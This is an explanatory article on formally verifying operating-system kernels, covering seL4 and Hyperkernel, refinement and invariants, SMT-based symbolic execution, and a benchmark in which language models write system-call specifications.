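# Formal specifications written by language models for verifying operating-system kernels

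## Why verifying a kernel begins with a specification

An operating system is the software that shares one computer among many programs. Its kernel is the part that runs in the processor's most privileged mode and controls memory, devices and processes (running programs). Formally verifying a kernel means proving, with a computer checking the proof, that its code meets a formal specification, which is a description in a mathematically exact language of what the code must do. Small groups of experts have attempted such proofs since the late 1970s, writing the specifications by hand. Researchers now want to know whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write the specifications instead.

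### Kernels and system calls

Ordinary programs run without the kernel's privileges. The processor stops them from operating the disk directly or editing the tables that determine which memory they can reach. A program that needs such a thing done asks the kernel to do it by making a system call. *xv6* (Cox, Kaashoek and Morris, 2016), a textbook about a small teaching system of the same name, lists twenty of these calls, including `fork`, which creates a process, `open`, which opens a file, and `close`, which releases it. When a program makes a system call, the hardware raises the privilege level and starts a function at a fixed place in the kernel. When the function returns, the program continues without privileges.

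This arrangement is largely meant to stop programs from interfering with each other, whether through a bug or an attack. In MIT's lecture notes *OS design* (2025), designers are to assume that user code is "actively malicious" and that kernel code is trustworthy. If the kernel code is not trustworthy, no further layer protects the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues explain in *seL4* (2009) that the kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so any fault in it can undermine the correct operation of everything else.

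One example is a Linux flaw known as Copy Fail, which the research group Theori disclosed in April 2026. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a user with no special rights could overwrite four bytes in the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they could read. If that file held a program with administrator's rights, the user could become administrator and control every other program on the machine. A 732-byte script was enough to carry out the attack. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) reports that the flaw affected every mainstream Linux distribution with a kernel built since 2017.

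### Testing and formal verification

GhostLock, another Linux flaw that lets an ordinary user take over the machine, went unnoticed for even longer than nine years. It dates from 2011, and an AI tool found it in 2026 (Whittaker, 2026, *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*). Years of running and testing the code had exposed neither flaw.

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one, so even a large set of tests only samples the program's behaviour and can miss a rare failure. A 2010 version of the Klein paper for a wider readership, also titled *seL4*, illustrates this with a single line of C that divides the smaller of two integers by the larger. Two tests, one with 4 and 2 and the other with 8 and 16, execute all of the code and take both of its branches, which is full coverage by the usual measures. Yet the line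 fails whenever the larger number is zero, as it is for 0 and −1. This happens for about one in four billion pairs of 32-bit integers.

A human tester would think to try zero as the divisor, as the article acknowledges, but might not think to divide −2,147,483,648 by −1. The quotient is one more than the largest 32-bit signed integer, so the result is undefined in C. The article does not mention this case either, and the two remaining bugs it counts are both divisions by zero. This is a small reason to have a machine enumerate the cases.

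Formal verification replaces the sample with reasoning about all inputs at once. It treats the two numbers as unknowns and checks whether any values make the division go wrong, so it covers even the pairs that nobody thought to try. Before proof work began in earnest on seL4, a small kernel that Klein and colleagues built and verified, student projects and early use had uncovered 16 defects in its C code. Verification then found another 144. Most were mundane (typing errors, misreadings of the design), but many could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

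What "all inputs" covers depends on what the proof counts as an input. SC Media's *‘Bad Epoll’ vulnerability allows root access on Linux and Android* (2026) describes a Linux flaw that appears only when two activities inside the kernel try to free the same piece of memory at once, within a window of six processor instructions. Tests will seldom hit such a window. An AI model caught a related flaw in the same code but missed this one, which a researcher later found by hand. A proof rules out this kind of bug only if it covers simultaneous activity. The original proof of seL4 covers a kernel that runs on one processor and is designed so that such overlaps hardly arise.

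### Code, specification and proof

Division by zero is an error in any program, so a tool can search for it without knowing what the program is for. Many kernel errors can be recognised only by knowing what the kernel is supposed to do. For example, the CERT Coordination Center classes Copy Fail as a logic flaw, in which the kernel wrote four bytes where it should not have. A checker can recognise such a write as wrong only if someone has written down a rule that forbids it, such as that permission to read a file gives no power to change what other programs see in it.

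Kernel verification therefore involves three artefacts: the code, a formal specification, and a proof that the code refines the specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the code does. The specification has to come before the proof, because without it there is no theorem to prove and "correct" has no exact meaning for the kernel.

People obtain the proof in one of two ways. With a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a person writes the proof step by step and the program checks each step. The main advantage of this method, as *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes, is that a person can try to prove any property the assistant can express. Its drawback is that writing the proof by hand takes a lot of work. Engineers have nevertheless verified some substantial systems this way. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling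 Systems Software Verification* (2026) lists among them a C compiler, a file system that survives crashes, and a hypervisor, which is a program that runs several operating systems on one machine.

The alternative is to leave the search for a proof to an SMT solver, a program such as Z3 that decides whether a logical formula over integers, bit-vectors or arrays can be made true. A verifier, the program that checks code against a specification, constructs a formula that is true exactly when the code violates the specification. If the solver proves that the formula cannot be true, the code meets the specification for all inputs, within the verifier's stated assumptions. If the solver finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample, a concrete state and input for which the code violates the specification. Tools for ordinary programming work similarly. *Automating Formal Verification with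 Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes how users of Dafny, F\* and Verus annotate a program with specifications and invariants (properties that must hold whatever operation has run) and leave the solver to check the resulting proof obligations.

### What the proof of seL4 cost

The standard example of the first method is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel contains only the code that needs privileges, and device drivers and other services run as ordinary programs. seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, which later writers round to 10,000. The proof, in Isabelle, covered 7,500 lines of the C but not the assembly or the boot code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), the project's fullest account, breaks down the effort as follows.

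| Work on seL4 | Effort |
|---|---|
| Prototype in the language Haskell | 2 person-years |
| C code | 2 person-months |
| Abstract specification (what the kernel does) | 4 person-months |
| Executable specification (how it does it) | 3 person-months |
| Proof linking the two specifications | 8 person-years |
| Proof linking the executable specification to the C code | 3 person-years |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |

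People usually quote 11 person-years for the proof and 7 person-months for the specification. The proof figure leaves out the nine person-years spent on tools, some of which a later project could reuse; the team expected a second kernel of the same kind to need six person-years of proof. Of the seven person-months, four went into writing the abstract specification and three into setting up a translator that produced the executable specification from the Haskell prototype. The prototype itself took two person-years, which are counted under kernel development.

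The specification was still not finished after those months. Klein and colleagues report that the first proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and that about half of these involved bugs in the algorithms or the design. The proof therefore also helped debug the specification, and seven person-months is a low estimate of the effort needed to write one that survives a proof.

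Proving invariants took 80% of the effort on the first seL4 proof. An invariant might require that every backward link in the scheduler's list of threads points to the right element. This is easy to state, but the proof must show that no operation in the kernel breaks it, including operations that have nothing to do with scheduling. The whole development came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, which Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates at 3,500 printed pages. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites an empirical study in which proof length grew with the square of statement length. When the team later added a feature that touched less than 5% of seL4's code, repairing the proof took about a person-year.

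These figures are from 2009. In September 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reported that AI agents had helped to write a Rocq proof about the whole xv6 kernel, which is 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The paper says the work took 102 days from the initial idea. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, compared with about 25 for seL4, but length matters less when people no longer write the proof themselves.

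### What remains to be written

Automated solvers had begun to reduce the work of proof earlier. In *Hyperkernel*, Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017) started with xv6 and redesigned its system calls so that the Z3 solver could handle them. Z3 checked 50 system calls and other entry points to the kernel in about 15 minutes on an eight-core machine, without a hand-written proof. However, the kernel had to be built to suit the solver, and the team doubted that the method would scale to an unmodified existing kernel.

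Programmers still had to write the specifications, along with some invariants about the kernel's data. On seL4, the two specifications took about a twentieth of the combined effort of specifying and proving. Without the proof writing, specification becomes the main human task. It is also hard to delegate, because it requires knowing the kernel, the logic, and what the kernel's users are entitled to expect.

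*OSVBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns this task into a test for language models, based on Hyperkernel. The model receives an English description of what one system call should do and the C code that implements it. It also receives the verifier's assumptions, Python classes and constants to build with, and a few example system calls with their specifications. From this input of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it must write a Python specification that gives the conditions under which the call succeeds and the resulting kernel state. The verifier and Z3 do the proof, and the general properties that every kernel state must satisfy remain as experts wrote them.

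In many of the 245 tasks, the researchers planted a bug in the C code. The model has to specify what the system call should do, which may differ from what the code does. This is hard because the code is much more detailed than the English description. If the model transcribes faulty code into a specification, the specification will contain the same bug, and comparing the two won't reveal it.

The first question is whether language models can write specifications that pass a verifier's checks. Experiments can answer that, at least for particular models and kernels. The second is what passing shows. Klein and colleagues conceded in 2009 that their own proof "does not guarantee that the specification describes the behaviour the user expects", even though experts had written the specification and then spent years proving things about it. The third is how far a machine-checked result justifies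 trust in systems software when an AI wrote the code, the specification or the proof, and when the theorem does not cover the compiler and the hardware.

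## What a kernel specification says

OSVBENCH takes its form of specification from Hyperkernel, for which Nelson and colleagues wrote two specifications in Python. The state-machine specification covers the system calls one by one, and is the part that models write in OSVBENCH. The declarative specification covers general properties, such as that a process can write only to pages (fixed-size blocks of memory) that it owns. The state-machine specification has 804 lines and the declarative one has 263, while the kernel has 7,419 lines of C and assembly.

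The verifier checks the code against the state machine and the state machine against the general properties, but it never checks the code directly against the properties.

### The kernel as a state machine

Both specifications describe an abstract kernel state, which represents the kernel's memory in simplified form, using fixed-width integers and maps. One map, for example, gives the file behind each of a process's file descriptors, the small numbers the process uses to refer to its open files. The state contains no pointers or memory layout.

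A system call takes the kernel from one abstract state to the next. Chang and Li (2026), in *BODHI*, a study of how to prompt models for the OSVBENCH tasks, write the specification of a call as a function:

*f*(*S*, *a*) = (condition, *S*′)

Here *S* is the state before the call, *a* stands for the call's arguments, and *S*′ is the state afterwards. If the condition is true, *S*′ is *S* with the call's updates applied. If it is false, the call is rejected and *S*′ = *S*.

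Because *f* is a function, it gives exactly one next state for each state and set of arguments. It can describe a whole system call as one step because Hyperkernel runs on a single processor and keeps interrupts off until the call finishes.

Li and colleagues define a small grammar for these specifications. A specification can copy a state, assign new values to its fields, and choose between two states based on a condition, but it cannot loop. The Unix call `dup`, which gives a process a second descriptor for an open file, does not fit this grammar well because the kernel has to search for the lowest unused descriptor number. In Hyperkernel, the calling program picks the number and the kernel only checks that it is free.

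### Closing a file, step by step

The specification of `sys_close`, which Li and colleagues print in full, shows how this works. Each process has a table that maps its descriptors to entries in a file table for the whole system. Several descriptors can refer to the same entry, so each entry has a reference count, the number of descriptors that refer to it. The kernel may reuse an entry only when this count is zero.

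The call takes a process number and a descriptor. It succeeds if four conditions hold, each of which corresponds to a check in the C code:

| Condition in the specification | Error code in C if the check fails |
|---|---|
| The process number is above 0 and below the maximum number of processes | `ESRCH` |
| The descriptor is at least 0 and below the maximum per process | `EBADF` |
| The process is the one making the call, or it is a zombie | `EACCES` |
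| The descriptor refers to a file: its table entry is above 0 and below the size of the file table | `EBADF` |

A zombie is a process that has ended but whose records the kernel still holds. An ordinary Unix kernel closes all of a process's file descriptors when the process ends, which takes a loop. Hyperkernel's designers moved such loops out of the kernel, so another process has to close the zombie's descriptors one at a time. This is why `sys_close` needs a process number, whereas the usual Unix `close` takes only a descriptor.

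The C code runs its checks one after another and returns at the first failure. The specification joins the conditions with a logical "and", so their order doesn't matter. The printed specification also omits which error code to return, so a kernel that returned `EBADF` where it should return `EACCES` would still satisfy it.

If the conditions hold, the specification copies the old state and makes three changes to the copy. It sets the descriptor's table entry to 0, which stands for "no file", and lowers both the process's count of open descriptors and the file's reference count by one. The result is `new1` in the listing.

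The specification builds a further state, `new2`, which also sets the file's type to `FD_NONE` and its value, offset and opening mode to zero. The kernel moves to `new2` if the file's reference count in `new1` is zero, and to `new1` otherwise.

Suppose that descriptor 3 of process 7 and descriptor 0 of process 9 both refer to file 4, and that process 7 has one other file open. Process 7 closes its descriptor first, and then process 9 does the same:

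| | At the start | After process 7 closes descriptor 3 | After process 9 closes descriptor 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File behind descriptor 3 of process 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| File behind descriptor 0 of process 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Open descriptors of process 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Open descriptors of process 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference count of file 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Type of file 4 | as opened | as opened | `FD_NONE` |

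The first call leads to `new1`, because process 9 is still using the file. The second leads to `new2`, and the entry is free for reuse. If process 7 then tries to close descriptor 3 again, the last of the four conditions fails because the table entry is already 0, and the state does not change.

Li and colleagues reverse the two outcomes in their prose, giving `new1` when the count is zero and `new2` when it is not. This appears to be a slip, because the reversed version would wipe the file's entry while process 9 was still reading from it. The C code matches the listing, with a special branch for a count that has just fallen to zero.

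### Refinement

To compare this specification with the C code, the verifier needs an equivalence function that defines which contents of the kernel's memory correspond to which abstract state. The programmer writes this function by pairing variables in the code with fields of the abstract state. For example, one line requires the C variable `current`, which holds the number of the running process, to equal the field of the same name.

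Write *S* ∼ *M* when abstract state *S* and memory contents *M* correspond. Let *t*(*S*, *a*) be the next state that the specification gives, and *c*(*M*, *a*) the memory after the C code has run. Leaving aside the term *I* for a moment, the refinement theorem requires that a matching pair still match after any system call:

∀ *S*, *M*, *a*: *S* ∼ *M* ∧ *I*(*M*) ⇒ *t*(*S*, *a*) ∼ *c*(*M*, *a*) ∧ *I*(*c*(*M*, *a*))

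If the specification and the code start in corresponding states and receive the same arguments, they end in corresponding states. Refinement lets the code do anything the specification allows, but this specification allows only one next state, so the code must reach a state that corresponds to it.

The term *I* is the representation invariant, a set of facts about the kernel's data that the C code relies on without checking. For example, many system calls use `current` to look up the running process in an array, and if `current` could hold any number, the lookup could run past the end of the array. Hyperkernel's programmers state the permitted range once, in *I*, and the verifier proves that no system call breaks it. Testing `current` in every call would also prevent the error, but in a correct kernel the test would always succeed and only slow the call down.

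The specification of `sys_close` requires the descriptor's table entry to be less than the size of the file table, but the printed C code only checks whether the entry is 0. The two can agree only if entries are always below that size.

Suppose the programmer leaves out the line of C that lowers the reference count. When process 7 closes its descriptor, the count goes from 2 to 1 in the specification but stays at 2 in memory. The two states no longer correspond, so the proof fails. The verifier also checks that the code has no low-level errors, such as division by zero or writes past the end of an array, and the specification doesn't have to list these.

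For each new system call, someone has to write the state-machine function, extend the equivalence function to cover any new data, and add to the representation invariant if necessary. Nelson and colleagues report that, once they had built their libraries, one of them could verify a new call within an hour if the declarative specification didn't change. That time excludes writing the C code and applies to someone who already knows the kernel and the verifier.

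### What the invariants add

Refinement cannot reveal a mistake that the code and the state machine share. If the programmer leaves the same line out of both, the reference count of file 4 stays at 2 on both sides and the proof succeeds.

The declarative specification can catch this mistake. It contains an invariant saying that the reference count of every file *f* equals the number of descriptors that refer to it:

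refcnt(*f*) = |{(pid, fd) : ofile(pid, fd) = *f*}|

Let *P* be the conjunction of all such invariants. The verifier has to prove that no system call can lead from a state that satisfies *P* to one that does not:

∀ *S*, *a*: *P*(*S*) ⇒ *P*(*t*(*S*, *a*))

This must hold for the transition *t* of every system call. Before the faulty `sys_close` runs, two descriptors refer to file 4 and its count is 2, so the invariant holds. After the call, only one descriptor refers to the file but the count is still 2, so the invariant fails and the verifier reports the state machine as wrong. In a running kernel, this fault would slowly leak file entries, because the count could never return to zero and the file's entry would never become free. A `dup` that does not raise the count is more dangerous, because the first `close` would bring the count to zero and wipe an entry that another descriptor still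 refers to.

Nelson and colleagues found a related bug in their own file table. Some system calls treated an entry as free when its reference count was zero, and others when its type was `FD_NONE`, but the two fields did not always change together. The state machine and the C code had the same bug, and the reference-counting invariant exposed it. The final version of `sys_close` avoids this by setting the type to `FD_NONE` in the same step that brings the count to zero.

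The invariants exposed two more bugs in the state machine. One involved the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. The kernel could reclaim pages of a device's address table while another table still pointed to them, and this bug was again in both the state machine and the code. The other was a similar bug in interrupt handling. Three bugs in one project are few, but the kernel's own designers made them.

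An invariant must be strong enough for the verifier to prove that every system call preserves it. A weaker version of the reference-counting rule requires only that no descriptor refer to a file whose count is zero. This is the property a kernel's users care about, and a correct kernel satisfies it, but the verifier could not prove it from that rule alone. Suppose two descriptors refer to file 4 but its count is 1. The weak rule holds because the count is not zero. A correct `sys_close` then lowers the count to 0 while one descriptor remains, which breaks the rule. A correct kernel never reaches that starting state, but the proof considers every state that satisfies *P*, reachable or not. The exact equality excludes that state and implies the weak rule.

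Z3 cannot efficiently check the equality by counting a set, so the verifier instead uses an ordering of all descriptors in which those that refer to file 4 come first. A count of 2 is correct if the first two descriptors in this order refer to file 4 and none of the later ones do. The specification of `sys_close` therefore lowers the count and also records which descriptor no longer refers to the file.

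Both theorems concern single steps, so they guarantee something about a running kernel only if it starts in a good state. Hyperkernel therefore tests the representation invariant at boot, before starting the first process, and halts if the test fails. For *P*, the researchers constructed an initial state and checked that it satisfied the invariants. This also showed that *P* does not contradict itself. If it did, no state would satisfy it, and the implication from *P*(*S*) to *P*(*t*(*S*, *a*)) would be true for every system call, even an incorrect one.

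Nelson and colleagues found the declarative specification easier to review than the state machine and closer to what they had in mind when designing the kernel. But it could not replace the state machine, because only the state machine gives the purpose of each system call. The invariants limit what the calls may do together, so a `sys_close` that did nothing would preserve every invariant, since a state that satisfies *P* still satisfies it if nothing changes.

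Li and colleagues point out that if a model wrote both the state machine and the invariants, a proof might succeed only because the invariants were too weak to expose an error.

### Tests and descriptions in English

A test of `sys_close` might set up the two descriptors from the example, close one, and check that the count is now 1. The specification gives the same result for this case and also covers every other combination of processes, descriptors and files, so a tester could use it to work out the expected result of any test.

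An English description can also cover all cases, but it leaves choices open. For example, the description of `sys_close` that models receive includes marking the descriptor "as unused", but not the value that means unused. It also requires a valid process identifier, while the specification must give the exact range of valid identifiers.

An English description can also be weaker than the formula it accompanies. Li and colleagues paraphrase one of Hyperkernel's invariants as the rule that a page with an owner is not free. The formula requires that a valid page have a valid owner if and only if it is not free, so it also forbids a valid page that is in use but has no valid owner, which the English permits.

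Linux developers are trying something between the two. Levin (2026), in *[PATCH v3 6/9] kernel/api*, proposed a structured description of the Linux version of `close`, with labelled fields for its parameters, errors, locks and side effects. One field gives a state transition in which the file's reference count goes from *n* to *n*−1. Most of the content is still English prose, which a solver cannot use as a premise. According to one sentence, closing the file releases all advisory locks that the process holds on it, but according to an earlier passage, two of the three kinds remain until the last descriptor closes. A reader can work out the meaning from context, but a formal specification would have to state when each kind of lock is released.

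In Hyperkernel's specifications, a call that fails leaves the state unchanged. Linux's `close` would not fit this pattern, because it releases the descriptor first and then writes out any remaining data, and that write can fail. Levin therefore warns that `close` can return an error even though the descriptor is closed, and that a program that retries the call may close some other file. A specification of the Linux call would have to specify the error code separately from the change of state.

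POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, does not specify whether a file descriptor is still open after a signal interrupts `close`. A formal version would have to allow both outcomes, so it could not be written as a function that returns a single next state. Linux always closes the descriptor, which is one of the permitted outcomes, so it would refine such a specification.

### Restating the code

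The state-machine specification of `sys_close` looks much like the C code, with the same checks and the same counts lowered. Chang and Li treat writing the specification as translation, and their guide for models includes the rule that the negation of each error check in C becomes a validity condition.

The resemblance is limited because the abstract state often has a different structure from the kernel's data. The C code finds the owner of a page of device memory by reading a device number from the page's record and looking that device up in a table. The abstract page has no field for a device number. Its owner is a device, and that device's owner is a process. One model in Li and colleagues' experiments copied the C expression, and its specification failed with an error because the field did not exist.

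A specification translated from the code can repeat the code's mistakes. If a programmer forgot the check that stops one process from closing another's files, the translation rule would produce a specification without that condition, and the refinement proof would succeed. To notice the omission, the specification writer needs the English description or some other knowledge of what the call is for. Hyperkernel's experts had that knowledge and still made the same mistakes in the code and the specification, which suggests that writing the two separately is only a partial safeguard.

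### Descriptions for fuzzing

The term "system-call specification" has another meaning in research on fuzzing, which is testing with large numbers of generated inputs. Syzkaller, a widely used fuzzer for the Linux kernel, generates sequences of system calls and monitors the kernel for failures. The kernel's first checks would reject most calls with random arguments, so developers write specifications that describe the calls in a special language, syzlang. *KernelGPT* (Yang, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) used GPT-4 to write these specifications from the kernel's source code.

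A syzlang description of a graphics driver, for example, gives the name of the device file to open and the types of the arguments, and limits a priority value to between 0 and 3. It also requires later calls to use the descriptor that the opening call returned. These details help the fuzzer make valid calls, but the description does not specify the kernel state that should follow. For `close`, it could require a descriptor that an earlier call had opened, but it would not specify that a reference count should fall from 2 to 1.

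Syzkaller therefore recognises mainly failures that would be bugs in any program, such as crashes, memory leaks and processes that hang. It would detect a wrong reference count only if it eventually led to one of these failures. Even with this limit, Syzkaller found 24 previously unknown bugs in Linux, 11 of which received CVE numbers, using descriptions of 532 more system calls that KernelGPT produced for $34.

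Automatic checks of these descriptions cover mostly syntax, so Yang and colleagues examined 313 of them by hand and found three with wrong command numbers and nine with wrong types. Such mistakes make the fuzzer waste some of its calls or miss part of a driver, but any crash it finds is still real. A mistake in a formal specification does more harm, because the specification defines what counts as correct in the proof.

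## How a verifier compares kernel code with a specification

Hyperkernel's verifier compares a system call's C code with its Python specification by translating both into logical formulas. It then uses the Z3 solver to search for a starting state and arguments for which their results differ.

A bug from xv6 is small enough to follow through each step. When a program asks xv6 to read from a file, it passes the address of a buffer and the number of bytes to put there. The kernel must check that the buffer lies within the program's own memory, which starts at address 0. Li and colleagues print the faulty check among the xv6 bugs on which they modelled those in OSVBENCH:

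```c
if ((uint)i >= proc->sz || (uint)i + size > proc->sz)
    return -1;
```

Here `i` is the address of the buffer, `size` is its length, and `proc->sz` is the process's memory limit. The check returns an error if the buffer starts at or beyond the limit, or ends beyond it. It does not reject a negative size.

### From C to LLVM IR

The verifier works on LLVM IR, which LLVM's front end, Clang, produces from the C code. Nelson and colleagues chose LLVM IR because its rules are simpler than those of C and leave fewer cases undefined. Unlike machine code, it has types and leaves out machine details such as the stack pointer.

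The bounds check shows the difference. In C, both `i` and `size` are signed. The `(uint)` converts only `i` to an unsigned number, but an implicit rule of the language then converts `size` as well before the addition. A verifier for C would need to model this rule and many others like it. In LLVM IR, an integer is just a row of bits, and the instruction determines how to read them:

```
%sum  = add i32 %i, %size
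%over = icmp ugt i32 %sum, %limit
```

`i32` means 32 bits, and `ugt` means "unsigned greater than". Clang has already applied the rules of C, so the verifier needs only the meaning of these two instructions. Hyperkernel's programmers could therefore use awkward parts of C, such as `goto`, whereas seL4's had to keep to a subset of C.

The proof then holds for the LLVM IR, not the C source, so it doesn't require trusting Clang. If Clang mistranslated the check, the verifier would examine the mistranslated version, which is also the one that ends up in the kernel. Applying the proof to the running kernel still requires trusting the later translation from LLVM IR to machine code.

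### Running code on symbols

An ordinary run of the check with `i` = 100, `size` = 20 and a limit of 4096 follows one path through the code and covers one input. In symbolic execution, the verifier gives each variable a symbol in place of a number. At each branch it follows both directions and records the condition for taking each one. C evaluates the right side of `||` only if the left side is false, so the check has three paths:

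| Condition for taking the path | Result |
|---|---|
| i ≥ limit | −1 (error) |
| i < limit and i + size > limit | −1 (error) |
| i < limit and i + size ≤ limit | 0 (accepted) |

Every input satisfies exactly one of these conditions. The paths can therefore be merged into a single expression, where ite(*c*, *x*, *y*) stands for *x* if *c* is true and *y* otherwise:

result = ite(i ≥ limit, −1, ite(i + size > limit, −1, 0))

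The specification is easier to translate than the kernel code. Operators such as `And` or `==` build formulas instead of computing values when Python code applies them to Z3's symbols, so the verifier only has to run the specification once to translate it.

The number of paths can double with every branch, so twenty branches in a row can produce about a million paths. Merging the paths after each branch keeps the number down, but the merged expressions are harder for the solver to handle. *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the trade-off with a program of six machine instructions that computes the sign of a number *X*. The first instruction sets a register to 1 if *X* is negative and to 0 otherwise. Merging the two cases gives one state in which the register holds the if-then-else expression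 ite(*X* < 0, 1, 0), which halves the remaining work.

Merging causes problems when it affects the program counter, the register that holds the position of the next instruction. After the program's branch, the merged counter is ite(*X* < 0, 4, 2). A simple verifier cannot use this expression to look up a single instruction, so it treats every instruction in the program as a possible next step and may never finish. Serval, the paper's framework, splits the state again wherever the counter has several possible values and leaves the other registers merged.

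Every loop must have a fixed maximum number of iterations, because the verifier unrolls loops, treating each iteration as more code. Without that limit, symbolic execution never ends and so never produces a formula to give to Z3.

### Integers and memory as formulas

The verifier represents a 32-bit integer as a bit-vector, a row of 32 bits that follows the same arithmetic as the processor. In the bounds check, −50 becomes the unsigned number 4,294,967,246. Adding 100 gives 4,294,967,346, which is too large for 32 bits, so the processor drops the carry and is left with 50. A solver that used unbounded integers would keep the large number, find it above the limit, and conclude that the check rejects the buffer.

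Memory becomes a set of uninterpreted functions. The solver assumes only one thing about such a function, that equal inputs give equal outputs. For example, the tables of file descriptors become a function ofile(pid, fd), whose values Z3 can choose freely where no formula restricts them. If process 7 closes descriptor 3, the memory afterwards is a new function that differs from the old one at a single point:

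ofile′(pid, fd) = ite(pid = 7 ∧ fd = 3, 0, ofile(pid, fd))

The formula's length does not depend on the number of entries in the table. The maps in the abstract state are also uninterpreted functions, so the equivalence function can relate them directly to the kernel's memory, for example by requiring that the descriptor tables in memory and in the abstract state agree on every entry.

A device can change its memory between two reads, so the verifier gives each read a new symbol that may stand for any value. The proof therefore covers whatever the device might have written.

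### Undefined behaviour

Some operations have no defined result, and a compiler may assume that they never happen. If one did happen, the machine code might do something that appears in neither the C nor the formula. LLVM IR has three kinds of undefined behaviour, which the verifier handles as follows:

| Kind | Example | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Division by zero | Proves that it cannot happen |
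| Undefined value | A read from memory that the program never set | Uses a new symbol that may have any value |
| Poison value | A signed addition that overflows | Proves that it cannot arise |

The verifier treats poison more strictly than necessary. In LLVM IR, a poison value does harm only if it reaches an operation with an effect, such as a write to memory, but the verifier rejects any code that could produce a poison value. It can therefore reject harmless code, though this strictness never causes it to accept faulty code.

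None of these checks catches the xv6 bug, because C defines unsigned addition to wrap around. To find it, a verifier needs a specification of which buffers the kernel should accept.

### The query and the counterexample

The kernel should accept a buffer if its size is not negative, it starts below the limit, and it ends no later than the limit. In Z3's Python interface, the comparison with the code takes a few lines:

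```python
i, size, limit = BitVecs('i size limit', 32)

code = And(ULT(i, limit), ULE(i + size, limit))

spec = And(size >= 0, ULT(i, limit),
           ULE(ZeroExt(32, i) + ZeroExt(32, size),
               ZeroExt(32, limit)))

solve(code != spec)
```

`ULT` and `ULE` are the unsigned versions of "less than" and "at most", while `>=` is signed. `code` is the condition for the accepting path in the table of paths. `spec` widens the numbers to 64 bits before adding them, so the sum cannot wrap around. The last line searches for values on which `code` and `spec` disagree.

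This query is satisfiable, and one solution is `i` = 100, `size` = −50 and `limit` = 4096:

| | Code | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Not checked | −50 is negative |
| Start of buffer | 100 < 4096 | 100 < 4096 |
| End of buffer | 50 ≤ 4096 | Over 4 billion, so above 4096 |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |

The solution is a counterexample that a programmer can run as a test. The bug is dangerous because any later code that reads the size as unsigned will interpret −50 as more than four billion bytes.

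The developers of xv6 repaired the check by adding `size < 0 ||` at the front. With the matching condition `size >= 0` in `code`, the query is still satisfiable. For example, if `i` is 4,000,000,000, `size` is 2,000,000,000 and `limit` is 4,100,000,000, the buffer ends beyond the limit. But the 32-bit sum wraps around to 1,705,032,704, so the repaired code accepts the buffer.

This counterexample cannot occur in xv6, which keeps every process below 2 GB. The solver needs that fact as a representation invariant, here `ULT(limit, 2**31)`. Both `i` and `size` are then below 2³¹, so their sum fits into 32 bits. Z3 finds the query unsatisfiable, which means that the repaired check agrees with the specification for every buffer and every limit below 2 GB. The verifier would also have to prove that no system call breaks the invariant.

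For a whole system call, the query is the negation of the refinement theorem, in the same notation:

∃ *S*, *M*, *a*: *S* ∼ *M* ∧ *I*(*M*) ∧ ¬(*t*(*S*, *a*) ∼ *c*(*M*, *a*) ∧ *I*(*c*(*M*, *a*)))

A solution is a pair of matching states, with arguments *a*, that leads to states that no longer match or that violate the invariant. Z3 may also time out without finding a solution or ruling one out.

To keep this rare, Hyperkernel's designers mostly avoided formulas that contain "for all". They needed such formulas for the general properties in the declarative specification, and the wording then mattered a great deal. One property is that no two processes share the same top-level page table. The obvious formula compares every pair of processes, and Z3 can get lost in the combinations. The designers instead used a function that leads from each page table back to its owner:

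owned-by(own(*o*)) = *o*

If two processes shared a table, this function would have to return both of them for the same input, which no function can do. The formula therefore means the same as the obvious one, that no two processes share a table, but refers to only one process at a time.

### Reading a counterexample

Nelson and colleagues show the verifier's output for a version of `dup` in which the programmer forgot to increase the file's reference count. Process 32 has file 1 open as descriptor 1 and calls `dup` to copy it to descriptor 0. Before the call, the count is 1 in both the specification and memory. Afterwards, it is 2 in the specification but still 1 in memory. The output also marks the clause of the equivalence function that no longer holds.

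Early counterexamples were much harder to read because they contained the entire kernel state, with every process, descriptor and page table. The researchers had to extend the verifier to reduce the state and mark the violated conditions. When a mistake in the state machine broke one of the general properties, Z3 sometimes failed to construct a counterexample. Temporarily lowering the maximum number of processes or pages usually solved this, and the small cases were enough to find the bugs.

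A counterexample shows that the code and the specification disagree, but not which of them is wrong. In the bounds check, a reader can tell that a buffer of −50 bytes makes no sense. A programmer who trusts the specification will read the counterexample as a bug in the code. But when someone is testing a specification that a language model wrote, the counterexample may mean either that the model made a mistake or that it correctly described a call whose code contains a planted bug.

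### Designing a kernel for the solver

Symbolic execution works well on system calls without loops, but many Unix calls need loops. Hyperkernel's designers therefore required every trap handler (the kernel code that responds to a system call, interrupt or error) to be finite. This means that the number of steps has a small upper bound that does not depend on the size of the kernel's tables, so the tables can be large as long as each call touches only a few entries.

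The redesigned `dup`, in which the caller chooses the new descriptor, meets this requirement because the kernel checks one entry and has nothing to search. The Unix call `sbrk`, which enlarges a process's memory by any number of bytes, took more work. It needs a loop over the new pages, and each page may need new entries in a four-level page table. In their slides, Nelson and colleagues divide it into four calls, one for each level:

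| Call | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `alloc_pdpt` | A second-level page table |
| `alloc_pd` | A third-level page table |
| `alloc_pt` | A fourth-level page table |
| `alloc_frame` | A page for the program's data |

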